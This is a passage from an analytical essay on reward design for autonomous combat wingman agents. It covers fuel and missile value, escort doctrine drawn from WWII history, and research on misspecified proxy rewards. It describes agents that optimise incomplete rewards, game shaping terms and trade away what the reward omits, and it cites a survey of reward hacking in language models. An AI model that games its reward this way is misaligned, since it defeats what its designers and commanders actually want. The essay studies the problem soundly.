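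The score didn't account for fuel or weapons use. Eight of the 191 test wins by version 9b, the agent Lockheed entered, came when the opponent flew below the minimum altitude. Those wins would have taken no ammunition to end the fight, but they counted the same as the rest.

### Five minutes of afterburner

An afterburner sprays extra fuel into a jet's exhaust for more thrust. The F100-PW-229, one of the engines that power the F-16, produces 29,100 pounds of thrust this way, according to Purdue University, and it burns about 1.94 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust. In a full-length contest fight of 300 seconds, that comes to

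29,100 × 1.94 × 300 / 3,600 ≈ 4,700 pounds

The F-16 holds about 7,000 pounds of fuel internally, so one fight would use two-thirds of its internal fuel. With two external tanks, it holds 12,000 pounds, and the fight would use 39 percent.

The burn rate looks plausible compared with those of older fighters. The engine table in GlobalSpec's *Aircraft Engine Design, Second Edition* gives 1.97 for the F-4's engine and 2.20 for the small engine in the T-38 trainer. At full power without the afterburner, the F-16's engine produces 17,800 pounds of thrust and burns about 1,130 pounds of fuel in five minutes. The afterburner therefore adds 63 percent more thrust for roughly four times the fuel.

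These figures are for a stationary engine at sea level, and both thrust and fuel flow fall in thinner air. Neither Lockheed nor Heron published its agent's throttle settings, so the agents may have used the afterburner sparingly for reasons other than saving fuel, such as slowing down to tighten a turn. Many fights also ended early, but all 52 of version 9b's draws in 300 test fights lasted the full five minutes.

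Burning fuel can help an aircraft in a duel, because a lighter aircraft climbs and turns better. An F-16 weighs 19,700 pounds without fuel, so one that starts with full internal tanks and burns 4,700 pounds gets about 18 percent lighter. Lockheed's policies probably used the fuel reading mainly as a measure of weight. They can't have learned much from it about running out, because a full load of 7,000 pounds lasts nearly seven and a half minutes in full afterburner and the longest fight lasted five. Pope and colleagues don't give the starting load, but anything above about 4,700 pounds would have kept the engine running to the end.

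### What bingo fuel protects

UOAF, a flight-simulation group, quotes the reserve that bingo fuel includes from an older Air Force instruction: 1,000 pounds for early F-16s and 1,200 for later ones, still in the tanks as the aircraft begins its final approach. (The current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2F-16V3* (2026), may set different amounts.)

Suppose the flight home takes 2,000 pounds of fuel, bingo for a later F-16 is 3,200, and the aircraft enters a fight with 6,000. It can burn 2,800 pounds before it has to leave, which is just under three minutes of full afterburner. If the flight has set joker, the early warning, at 4,000 pounds, the pilot then has 51 seconds at full afterburner to leave the fight before reaching bingo. An agent that stays for five minutes at full afterburner has about 1,300 pounds left and runs out of fuel two-thirds of the way home. The contest would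 record a draw, or a win if the agent scored its kill in the last second, but the Air Force would lose the aircraft even though it was never hit.

The value of a pound of fuel depends on how much the aircraft has left, so a small fixed penalty for every pound burned wouldn't capture it. Suppose wind and traffic mean that the trip home could take anything from 1,800 to 2,200 pounds, with every amount in between equally likely. An aircraft that starts home with 5,000 pounds is no more likely to make it than one with 4,900. Between 1,800 and 2,200, each extra pound raises the chance of getting home by a quarter of a percentage point. If the aircraft is worth $30 million, about the ceiling for a CCA, each of those pounds is worth $75,000.

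A fixed penalty per pound of fuel would make the agent conserve too much early in the fight and too little near the end. Fuel beyond what the return flight needs has other uses, such as a longer patrol, so its value is rarely zero. If a commander sends a CCA on a one-way trip as a decoy, however, the fuel for the return flight is worth nothing. Bingo fuel, the level at which an aircraft must head home, handles most of this with a single threshold that the flight recalculates for each mission.

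### What a saved missile is worth

The value of ammunition depends on how many enemies may still appear. In *The Fighter Problem*, Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn (2011) analyze this for an aircraft with a fixed number of missiles. Enemies arrive at random, on average one per unit of time. At each encounter, the fighter decides how many missiles to fire. If the enemy survives, it shoots the fighter down with a fixed probability. The fighter tries to destroy as many enemies as possible in the remaining time t.

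Take a fighter that can never be shot down and has two missiles left, each with a chance h of hitting. A second missile fired at the present enemy matters only if the first one misses, so it adds h(1 − h) to the expected number of kills. Saved for later, it adds

h · (1 − e^(−t))

which is the chance of a hit times the chance that another enemy appears. The fighter should therefore fire the second missile now only if the first is more likely to miss than another enemy is to appear. With h at 0.7 and an enemy every ten minutes on average, it should hold the second missile back until the last 3.6 minutes of the mission.

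Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn prove that the best number of missiles for this invincible fighter to fire never falls as the remaining time shrinks, and that the fighter should fire everything it has when no time remains.

When the fighter is in danger, a missile fired now also protects the aircraft carrying the rest. In the extreme case, any enemy that survives is certain to shoot the fighter down. If the fighter has two missiles and each hits half the time, it should fire both at the first enemy, however many more may come. Having more missiles does not always mean it should fire more at once. With plenty of time left, it should fire three at an enemy if it has four, but only two if it has five. Firing two of five leaves three for the next encounter, enough to fire two again and keep one. Over a long mission, this yields about 1.59 expected kills, compared with 1.53 for firing three.

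The model assumes identical enemies and a known arrival rate. Real targets differ in importance, which gives a wingman even more reason to wait. Even in this simplified model, a fixed penalty per missile would be wrong, because the right penalty changes with the time left, the danger, and the number of missiles on board. The value of a kill also depends on the aircraft's purpose. Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn compare their fighter with a bomber that faces the same enemies but whose only goal is to reach its target, so a kill is worth only what it adds to the bomber's chance of arriving.

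### Why an episode that ends at the first kill teaches waste

Each of Lockheed's episodes, or complete simulation runs, had one enemy and ended when either aircraft was out of health. In Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn's terms, the time remaining, t, was always zero, and at t = 0 the best policy is to fire everything.

Adding a second target to the simulation doesn't solve the problem if the episode still ends at the first kill. Suppose a wingman has one missile, which always hits. An unarmed reconnaissance drone appears first. There is a 60 percent chance that an enemy fighter follows, and it will shoot the wingman down unless the wingman shoots first. A kill adds 1 point and losing the aircraft subtracts 5.

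| When the episode ends | Expected points for firing at the drone | Expected points for saving the missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the first kill | 1 | 0.6 |
| After both encounters | 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2 | 0.6 |

Under the short episode, the agent learns to fire at the drone, because the simulation stops before the enemy fighter arrives. Raising the penalty for losing the aircraft from 5 to 500 wouldn't help, since an agent that fires never incurs it. (A designer could still get some restraint from short episodes by making the fighter worth much more than the drone, because an agent that waits does reach the fighter. The agent would then save its missile for big rewards without learning that it is dangerous to be unarmed.)

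In the long episode, having the missile when the fighter arrives is worth 6 points, 1 for the kill and 5 for the aircraft it saves. If p is the chance that the fighter comes, the missile is worth 6p, which is 3.6 points at 60 percent, 0.6 at 10 percent, and nothing once the wingman is safely on its way home. The wingman should shoot the drone only if p is below one in six. A fixed penalty per shot, which some researchers have added to their rewards, can be right for only one value of p.

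Longer episodes don't help much if the agent discounts later rewards to almost nothing. At the rate Lockheed's selector used, a reward for landing 20 minutes later would shrink to about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ of its value. If a separate part of the agent managed fuel and weapons and made one decision a minute, the same discount factor of 0.99 per decision would preserve 82 percent of the reward. A layered design like Lockheed's could probably include such a part, but someone would have to build the longer mission first.

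### Missiles on an uncrewed wingman

These problems are harder to see in a gun duel than in a missile fight, because a CCA carries only a handful of weapons and can't reload in the air. Rogoway reports that Anduril's jet can carry weapons only under its wings, while General Atomics' can also carry them in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small. Once the bay is full, any additional missile would have to hang outside, making the aircraft easier to detect even if the missile is never fired.

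If an AIM-120 costs a round $1 million and each aircraft carries two, one load for the 500 CCAs that the Air Force wants by 2032 would be 1,000 missiles and cost $1 billion. That is about as much as the $996.5 million in procurement money that the service requested for the CCA programme in fiscal 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). If the aircraft fired two missiles at each target when one would do, they would run out after half as many targets.

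Purchase price is a poor guide to whether to shoot. Firing a million-dollar missile at a $50,000 drone is worth it if the drone is about to hit a tanker, but it is a mistake if the drone is harmless and the missile will be needed for a bomber ten minutes behind it.

For now, the Air Force doesn't intend to leave that judgement to the aircraft. In the July 2026 test, Anduril's jet fired an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target. The service's statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says that a human operator decides whether to release any weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence itself "within pilot-defined parameters".

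A human operator who knows the mission can save a missile for a later target, but the agent's flying still determines how much fuel is left and which shots the operator can choose from. An agent trained on a reward like Lockheed's may burn through its fuel to reach a firing position and then offer the operator a shot from so far away that the missile is likely to miss.

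## When does shooting down the enemy fail to protect the lead or serve the mission?

A wingman with plenty of fuel, a full load of missiles and a clear line of fire can still do harm by going after an enemy, because it often has to leave the aircraft it is there to protect to get the shot. The flight lead, or the bombers behind the lead, may then face the next attacker alone.

### An escort's choice

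Suppose an enemy fighter approaches the flight and then turns away, and a second one may be nearby. If the wingman chases the first, it has a 0.7 chance of a kill, and the lead has a 0.80 chance of surviving the mission. If the wingman stays with the lead, it fires only at an enemy that comes close, so its chance of a kill is only 0.2, but the lead's chance of survival is 0.95. These numbers are invented. The table shows the average results over 100 such sorties.

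| | Chase | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kills | 70 | 20 |
| Leads lost | 20 | 5 |
| Kills minus leads lost | 50 | 15 |
| Kills per lead lost | 3.5 | 4.0 |

A reward for kills favours chasing enemies over staying with the lead. A reward for kills minus losses does too, and it gives the lead the same value as one enemy. The ratio of kills to losses slightly favours staying, but it doesn't measure how many leads die.

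Let L be the cost of losing the lead, measured in kills. Staying is better if

0.2 − 0.05L > 0.7 − 0.20L

which means that L must be greater than 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3 kills.

Purchase prices alone would put L below that. If the lead flies an F-35 and the enemy is a jet of the same price, L is 1. If the enemy is a $30 million drone, a third of the price, L is 3. The wingman should then stay if the pilot's life and the rest of the mission are together worth more than about $10 million on top of the F-35's price. Against the jet, they would have to be worth about $210 million. A commander might well value them that highly if the lead is carrying the only weapon that can destroy the target.

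The threshold also depends on what the enemy knows. An enemy who has noticed that the wingman always chases could send a cheap drone to draw it away, and delay the real attack until the wingman has gone. If that cut the lead's chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.60, staying would be better if the lead was worth more than 1.4 kills.

If an enemy is already behind the lead, shooting it down may be the best protection available, and under the doctrine for supporting pilots, they should take the shot. But most of a good escort's work looks uneventful. In at least 75 of the 100 sorties in which the wingman stays, the lead survives and the wingman has no kill, which a duel score would record as a draw.

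### Why the Eighth Air Force released its escorts

The escort calculation covers a single mission, but an enemy that escapes can attack again later. Chasing adds 0.5 kills and 0.15 lost leads per sortie, so it saves more leads than it loses if each enemy that escapes would later shoot down more than 0.3 leads on average. The US Eighth Air Force took this kind of risk in early 1944.

The Eighth Air Force flew heavy bombers from England against Germany. Its fighters had been staying close to the bombers, in line with a 1942 Army Air Forces manual that told close escorts to seek combat only when their defensive role required it. The policy frustrated the pilots. On 3 November 1943, P-38s shot down three German aircraft without loss, but strict rules kept them from pursuing others, according to *Jimmy Doolittle* (Bishop, 2015), a study of the general who changed the policy.

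Doolittle took command of the Eighth Air Force on 6 January 1944. According to *Targeting the Luftwaffe* (Correll, 2018), he found a sign at its fighter headquarters that gave the fighters' first duty as bringing the bombers back alive, and had it replaced with one that gave their first duty as "to destroy German fighters". Accounts of the scene vary, but the minutes of a commanders' meeting on 21 January record the same change of policy. Doolittle told the meeting that protecting the bombers still mattered, but that fighters should destroy the enemy "rather than be content to keep him away".

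By the end of the month the escorts had spread out into formations 25 miles wide, with a squadron in front. Soon whole groups were flying 50 miles ahead to catch German fighters on the ground or as they gathered to attack. The Eighth also began to escort in relays. Each group covered the bombers for 150 to 200 miles, handed them over to the next group, and was then free to attack airfields on the way home.

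Doolittle even changed the pilots' score, giving them the same credit for aircraft destroyed on the ground as for those shot down in the air. According to Bishop, they destroyed only one aircraft on the ground in January, then 40 in February, 113 in March and 712 in the first half of April. The new credit can't explain all of this increase, since in April Doolittle also ordered fighter sweeps on days when the weather ruled out bombing. Pilots attacking targets on the ground had five times the casualty rate of those fighting in the air.

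Hunting German fighters served the commander's intent, which was to destroy the German air force. The Allies planned to invade Normandy that summer and needed control of the air to do it. Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had written to Doolittle at Christmas, telling him to destroy the enemy air force "in the air, on the ground and in the factories". Carl Spaatz, Doolittle's superior, used the bombers as bait. The bombers attacked aircraft factories and oil plants, which the Germans had to defend, and the American fighters waited for the defenders to come up.

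Bomber crews had reason to dislike the plan, because German fighters shot down 178 of the Eighth's heavy bombers in March and 314 in April. Doolittle had warned his commanders on 2 March that the benefits might take time to show. Losses then fell by about 100 bombers in May and kept declining. Correll puts the average monthly loss rate at 5.1 percent for 1943 and 1.9 percent for 1944. Allied intelligence had expected 1,100 to 1,250 German aircraft over the invasion, but the Germans flew only about 100 sorties on 6 June, by Bishop's count.

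Anyone who judged the new policy by bomber losses at the end of April would have cancelled it. An agent that heavily discounts future rewards has the same problem, because it would give full weight to the extra losses and almost none to the improved safety in June.

It is hard to say how much of the success came from releasing the escorts, because other things changed too. Within a few months the Eighth grew from 461 operational bombers to 1,655 and from 274 fighters to 882, including long-range P-51s that could fly all the way to Berlin. American bombing also disrupted aircraft production, and Germany later ran short of fuel. Doolittle's predecessor, Ira Eaker, had kept the fighters close to the bombers when he had few of them and most couldn't reach far into Germany. A fighter that left to chase German aircraft then might have opened a gap that no other fighter could fill, so Eaker's policy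 may have been right in 1943 but wrong a few months later.

The bet also depended on Germany losing experienced pilots faster than it could replace them, while the United States could replace its own losses. If a CCA leaves its lead to shoot down a cheap drone that the enemy can replace within days, the kill saves almost no one in the future, and the calculation for a single mission is about right.

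### Kills and bombers lost in Italy

The Fifteenth Air Force, which flew bombers from Italy, had seven fighter escort groups whose differing results allow a rough comparison. One was the 332nd, the unit of the black pilots now famous as the Tuskegee Airmen. In *Misconceptions About the Tuskegee Airmen*, Haulman (2016) counted the enemy aircraft each group shot down and the bombers lost to enemy aircraft while under the 332nd's escort.

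From June 1944 to April 1945 the 332nd shot down 94 aircraft, the fewest of the four groups that flew P-51s. The other three shot down 224.5, 252 and 278. But the 332nd lost only 27 of the bombers it escorted, compared with an average of 46 for the other six groups. Haulman thinks its pilots may have shot down fewer aircraft because they stayed closer to the bombers. In *Nine Myths About the Tuskegee Airmen*, he adds that they did so "as ordered", instead of chasing enemy aircraft in the distance.

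The other six groups, three of which flew P-38s, averaged about 170 kills. That was 76 more than the 332nd, but they also averaged 19 more bombers lost, or four extra kills for each extra bomber lost. A heavy bomber had a crew of about ten, so a commander who cared mainly about getting the crews home would prefer the 332nd's results, though Spaatz in early 1944 might have preferred those of the other groups.

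The comparison is crude. Fifteen of the 27 bombers fell on a single day, 18 July 1944, so one better or worse day could have changed the result. Haulman got the average of 46 by dividing all the Fifteenth's other losses to enemy aircraft by six, without adjusting for how often each group flew as an escort or how strong the opposition was. He also lists as a misconception that only the 332nd followed the official policy of staying with the bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From pilot training to fighter combat, Benjamin O. Davis* quotes his overall verdict that the Tuskegee Airmen and the other groups were "about equal".

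### Sorties without a shot

For some tasks, a perfect sortie includes no kills. For example, a CCA might have to watch an area with its radar for an hour so that the crewed fighters behind it can keep their own radars off. As the patrol begins, it detects a lone enemy drone that it could certainly shoot down, but the chase would take 12 minutes. If one enemy raid will cross the area at a random time during the hour, there is a one in five chance that it will cross unseen while the CCA is away. If an unseen raid does as much harm as ten kills do good, the expected harm from the chase is twice the benefit of shooting down the drone.

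A patrol that flies toward the enemy on one leg and away on the next would lose an average of half a point per step under the track-angle term of Lockheed's selector, even if it were flown perfectly.

Even a quick kill can spoil a mission. A strike flight trying to reach its target unnoticed may do best to let an enemy patrol go by, because a missile launch could alert the defences. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) point out in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that a fighter pilot may have to save resources, consider risk and limit sensor use to avoid detection, and that how much each matters depends on the mission. They note that earlier surveys of autonomous air combat concentrated on winning one-on-one fights, and recommend more research on cooperation.

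Some researchers now write rewards for missions of this kind. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone at every step for getting closer to its destination and gives it a large bonus for arriving. The drone loses points when it enters an area where the enemy can detect it, breaks the limits on where and how long it may fly, or fails the mission, and it gains none for shooting.

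This is a sensible objective for a drone that has to get past air defences alone, but an agent trained on it would make a bad escort. It would get no reward for turning back if the lead got into trouble halfway.

Winning the fight is still the usual objective, even in research on teams. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), for example, bases its shared rewards on victories and kills. The ready-made reward terms in *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for long-range combat, don't include keeping a protected aircraft safe or completing a mission.

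### RAND's strike mission

RAND, a nonprofit research institution, tried a broader task before the AlphaDogfight finals. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2020) describes agents that learned to work together against surface-to-air missiles. RAND connected open-source machine-learning software to a combat simulator that is standard in the US Defense Department, then trained the agents on highly simplified missions to suppress enemy air defences. The system was a prototype for helping people develop and test plans, and its agents weren't meant to fly real aircraft.

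An aircraft can be essential to a mission without destroying anything. As an invented example, suppose a missile site can hit aircraft 40 miles away, but a strike aircraft must come within 25 miles to fire. A jammer that cuts the site's range to 20 miles lets the strike aircraft fire safely from between 20 and 25 miles away. If each aircraft earned points only for its own hits, the jammer would get no reward to learn from. Rewarding it for the mission's result would encourage it to support the strike aircraft.

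RAND's agents did learn to cooperate. The strike aircraft exploited the effect of a jammer or decoy on a missile site. Zhang and colleagues also expected that trained agents could adapt fairly easily to changes in the number or positions of aircraft and missile sites.

The team found that reinforcement learning could be inefficient and prone to "learning collapse", in which an agent loses what it has learned. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Heron switched to the same year, helped because it limits how much each update can change the policy. It remained unclear how much computing a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites would take.

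Records of real missions would teach an agent very little about what leads to failure. Few missions have been flown against air defences, compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and virtually all of them succeeded. The agent therefore has to learn about failure from a simulator, and it will also learn any mistakes in how the simulator models missiles or jamming.

A designer who moves from a duel to a mission must also decide what the mission is worth. Zhang and colleagues warn that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, so designers must take care to "accurately capture risk and intent". If a designer gives 10 points for destroying a missile site and takes away 1 for each aircraft lost, the agents gain a net point by losing nine aircraft to destroy one site. That might be acceptable if the nine were cheap decoys and the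 site blocked the whole campaign. But if the commander only needed the site suppressed for ten minutes while the bombers flew past, the agents would have lost nine aircraft to do what a jammer could have done.

RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compared AI with older mathematical planning methods for routing a group of aircraft into enemy airspace. The criteria for a good route are that it reduces the risk to pilots, gives the enemy little information and makes the mission more likely to succeed, and they don't include shooting down enemy aircraft.

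### A partner who flies differently

RAND's agents cooperated with other software. A CCA has to support a human lead, which means predicting what the lead will do. Brett Darcey of Heron told Overt Defense that this would be a problem for the agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. A human wouldn't fly the head-on passes that it favoured. If it went into a two-against-two fight expecting its wingman to fly them too, he said, "Falco is going to have a problem". (Falco was Heron's name for the agent, after a wingman in the Star Fox video games.)

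For example, suppose a pair wins 80 percent of its fights if both aircraft attack head-on, 70 percent if both circle round to the enemy's flanks, and 40 percent if they use different tactics. An agent that trains with copies of itself will settle on the head-on attack and win 80 percent. If it then flies with a human who always goes for the flank, the pair will win only 40 percent. The agent could raise that to 70 percent by going for the flank too, but it hasn't learned to do so because its training partners never flew that way.

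A heavier penalty for losing the lead wouldn't fix this on its own. The agent might try harder to protect the lead, but it would have learned to do so with a lead that flies head-on at the enemy. When a human lead turned away, the agent could end up out of position to protect them.

Darcey thought imitation learning, in which an agent learns from examples of human behaviour, could help agents anticipate people. He also wanted people to understand the agent. He recalled that people who had played the video game Dota 2 alongside OpenAI's bot said it felt like solving a puzzle, because they had to work out what it needed them to do. A pilot in combat has little time to work that out.

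Agents have since flown in simulated team fights as well as duels. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor study simulated two-against-two intercepts that autonomous agents flew for a later DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025), agents that trained partly by self-play won 80 percent of simulated fights between teams of ten. Their opponents chose at random, with fixed odds, among three styles of flying, so the agents faced some variety. But their teammates had learned to fly the same way they had, unlike a human lead.

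## Why can optimising an incomplete reward make the omitted things worse?

An escort that chases an enemy fighter cannot spend that time beside its lead aircraft. A reward that counts only kills gives no credit for protecting the lead, so the agent scores more by going for the kill whenever the two conflict.

The same thing can happen with any proxy objective, meaning a measurable goal used in place of what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than at the start.

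### Kills and fuel on one budget

Suppose a commander values a sortie at

√k + √f

where k stands for kills and f for fuel saved, in arbitrary units. The square roots mean that the first bit of either is worth more than the last. Fuel burned to get a shot doesn't come home, so the two share a budget: k + f = 1. The best split is half and half.

The proxy counts only k. The table follows an agent that starts out timid and gets steadily better at raising its score.

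| Kills (the proxy score) | Fuel saved | Value to the commander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At first the proxy works well, and the commander gains as the agent improves. Past the halfway point, the score keeps rising while the value to the commander falls from 1.41 to 1. The value falls by only 0.15 between 0.5 and 0.9, then by another 0.26 over the last tenth. An incomplete reward can therefore look fine when the agent is mediocre. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language models, describes a similar course in which a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but later stops doing so.

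When the agent has reached 0.9, the commander would gain three times as much from putting a little more of the budget into fuel as into kills, but the proxy still gives fuel no value.

### How far the omitted things can fall

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value any number of attributes, and the proxy covers only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

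If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if some fuel were left, the agent could trade a little of it for a few more kills, so it wouldn't have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising, and add that the final state may not even be bad.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes the world below any given level of value. The first, roughly, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

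In the kills-and-fuel example, the value can't fall below 1 because saved fuel can't go below zero and the square root of zero is zero. With logarithms in place of the square roots, the value would have no lower limit. It would be −1.4 at the even split, −4.6 with a hundredth of the budget left for fuel, and −13.8 with a millionth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. Optimising a proxy that includes any two of the four leaves total value lower than it was at the start.

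According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), referees questioned whether the paper's results apply to current real-world settings and said its conditions weren't very transparent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically been benign.

For a wingman, the unlimited version of the theorem is probably too strong, because a single sortie can lose at most the aircraft, the lead and the mission, which is terrible but finite. The weaker result is still a problem, because an agent that optimises hard will give up whatever the reward omits if doing so gains more of what the reward counts.

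### When leaving something out does no harm

Every reward function leaves out almost everything about the world, but most of these omissions don't matter. For example, a dogfight reward doesn't need a term for the aircraft's colour, because the agent can't change it.

Leaving fuel out of the reward was harmless in the contest, because fights were probably too short for an agent to run out and the score gave no credit for unused fuel.

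Omitting something also does little harm if people barely value it, like the return fuel of a decoy on a one-way trip. If fuel had a tenth of its weight in the worked example, so that value was √k + 0.1√f, the highest possible value would be 1.005. The agent that counted only kills would get 1, about half a percent less.

Optimising an incomplete reward sometimes improves what the reward omits. An agent rewarded only for kills still protects its lead when it shoots down a fighter on the lead's tail. But when the enemy turns away and the agent follows, pursuing the kill no longer protects the lead. A designer who tested only the first situation would conclude that the reward for kills was enough.

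Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that leaving attributes out of the reward is also safe if the agent can't affect them and the proxy weighs the remaining attributes correctly, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They admit that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things.

People can also keep changing the proxy. At each update, it should cover the attributes that currently give people the most value per unit of resource. In the example, the designer would switch the reward from kills to fuel once kills passed 0.5. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for people to respond. Without those assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. A gun fight lasts seconds, which is too short for anyone to rewrite the reward. People have time to do so between training runs, and Lockheed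 did revise its rewards then, but only to win more duels.

### Absent, free or wrongly priced

The theorem describes an agent that can trade away the omitted thing while it is learning. Lockheed's duel agent could do this with fuel, but not with a flight lead, because its training never included one. It therefore never learned to sacrifice a lead for a kill, and its behaviour around one would be an unintended result of what it learned about enemies.

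| Kind of omission | Examples in Lockheed's duel agent | What happens | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent from the simulation | The lead, other friendly aircraft, the mission, ammunition | Training neither protects it nor trades it away, and the agent's behaviour towards it is accidental | Someone has to build it into the simulator and into the agent's observations before a reward can refer to it |
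| Present but free | Fuel, smooth flying | The agent uses up as much as helps it win | A reward term, and missions long enough for the shortage to hurt |
| Priced at the wrong rate | The agent's own survival | The agent trades away too much of it or too little | A rate that matches what the commander would accept on that mission |

Collisions, the main danger of a head-on attack, probably belong with the absent things too.

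Partly correcting an omission can make the agent's behaviour worse. If engineers add a lead aircraft to the simulator but no reward for its survival, the agent loses nothing when the lead is shot down and can learn to exploit it. It might let an enemy chase the lead, because an enemy occupied with another aircraft flies predictably and is easier to shoot. An agent trained without a lead would have no chance to learn this tactic.

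Including something in the reward at the wrong weight may be the least serious case, depending on the form of the term. Suppose the reward in the worked example gives fuel half its proper weight, as √k + 0.5√f. The agent then puts four-fifths of the budget into kills, and the commander gets 1.34, compared with 1 when fuel is left out and 1.41 when it has its proper weight. Even a quarter of the proper weight gives 1.21.

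With a fixed weight per unit of fuel, a small error in the weight matters much more. If the reward is k + 0.9f, using any amount of fuel for kills instead of saving it raises the reward slightly, so the agent uses all of it and the result is again worth 1 to the commander. At k + 1.1f the agent saves all its fuel and never fights, which is also worth 1. Real fights aren't this extreme, because the second minute of afterburner usually gains less than the first. But a designer can still choose nearly the right weight and get the wrong behaviour if the term has the wrong shape.

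### When a shaping term becomes the goal

Adding to a reward can also cause problems. DeMay and colleagues warned that shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example. An agent can reach a final goal with a very large reward, but doing so commits it to a long stretch with no reward. If the designer also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent's best policy is to stay at that step forever.

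Suppose a dogfighting agent earns 1 point for each second it spends behind the enemy's tail and 50 for the kill, which ends the fight. With four minutes left, it can earn about 50 points by shooting the enemy down, or 240 by following it until time runs out, which the contest would record as a draw.

Lockheed's weights avoided this trap. Under the published formulas, the Control Zone policy earns about 1 point per step for sitting behind an opponent and 3 more while the opponent is in its sights. If full health is 1, a kill from 2,000 feet takes 125 steps and is worth about 286 points after discounting, while sitting behind the opponent forever without hitting it is worth about 100. Shooting was worth more only because the team gave the larger reward to having the opponent in its sights.

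A designer can remove the incentive to linger on an opponent's tail by rewarding changes in position. An agent that gains 5 points for reaching the tail and loses 5 for leaving it earns nothing more by staying there.

APL's preferred alternative, a series of increasingly difficult tasks, avoids shaping. But it doesn't fix the reward's omissions, because the series ends in the same duel with the same score. The agent would still have no incentive to save fuel.

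### Reading a reward in the setting it was written for

A person told to "get the enemy off the range as fast as you can" doesn't conclude that running over a colleague is fine. The instruction doesn't mention colleagues because the speaker wasn't thinking about them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tries to give a machine the same common sense by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

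Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true goal w* writes the reward w is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in training)

where β is larger for a more competent designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward it received to the goals that could have led to it. Any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training remain equally plausible, if they were equally plausible before.

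An agent could have a designer who would hate it to shoot a friendly aircraft, or one who wouldn't mind. Before seeing any reward, the agent is 99 percent sure that it has the first. In a simulator with one enemy and no friendly aircraft, both designers would write the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from it about which designer it has and should still be 99 percent sure. If the simulator did include friendly aircraft, a missing penalty for shooting them would be evidence that the designer doesn't mind. If the caring designer forgets the penalty 5 percent of the time and the other always leaves it out, the agent should then be about 83 percent sure that its designer cares, which is still a good reason not to fire through the lead aircraft. An agent that takes the reward literally treats the friendly aircraft as worth nothing in both cases.

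Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world they call Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass, and writes a reward for maps that contain no lava. The test maps are 5 percent lava. A robot that optimises the written reward may drive straight through it. A second robot works out a range of goals the designer might have had, and picks the route with the best worst-case result across them. Averaging over the goals would discard its uncertainty about them. In the simplest versions of the test, the second robot reliably avoided the lava.

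It did almost as well when it had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, because lava produced unfamiliar numbers. All the methods did much worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it was quite likely to mistake some lava for the target.

That last result is a problem for Lockheed's agent. Its inputs don't include which side the other aircraft is on, so a friendly F-16 wouldn't produce unfamiliar numbers. Inverse reward design can make an agent careful about things that look new, but the agent still has to be given inputs that distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

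Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. A wingman that avoided everything its designers hadn't foreseen would be of little use in a war, where the enemy tries to do the unexpected. The researchers suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it repeatedly solves a planning problem, which is easy on a small grid but hard in a flight simulator.

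A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as evidence about one underlying goal. This is easier for designers, and the combined reward performs better. For a wingman, they might write one reward for a duel, one for an escort and one for getting home short of fuel. The duel reward could then safely omit the lead aircraft, because the escort reward would cover it. But designers can't write a reward for a situation they haven't thought of, so the list of environments can be incomplete too.

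### Was the reward wrong, or only its reuse?

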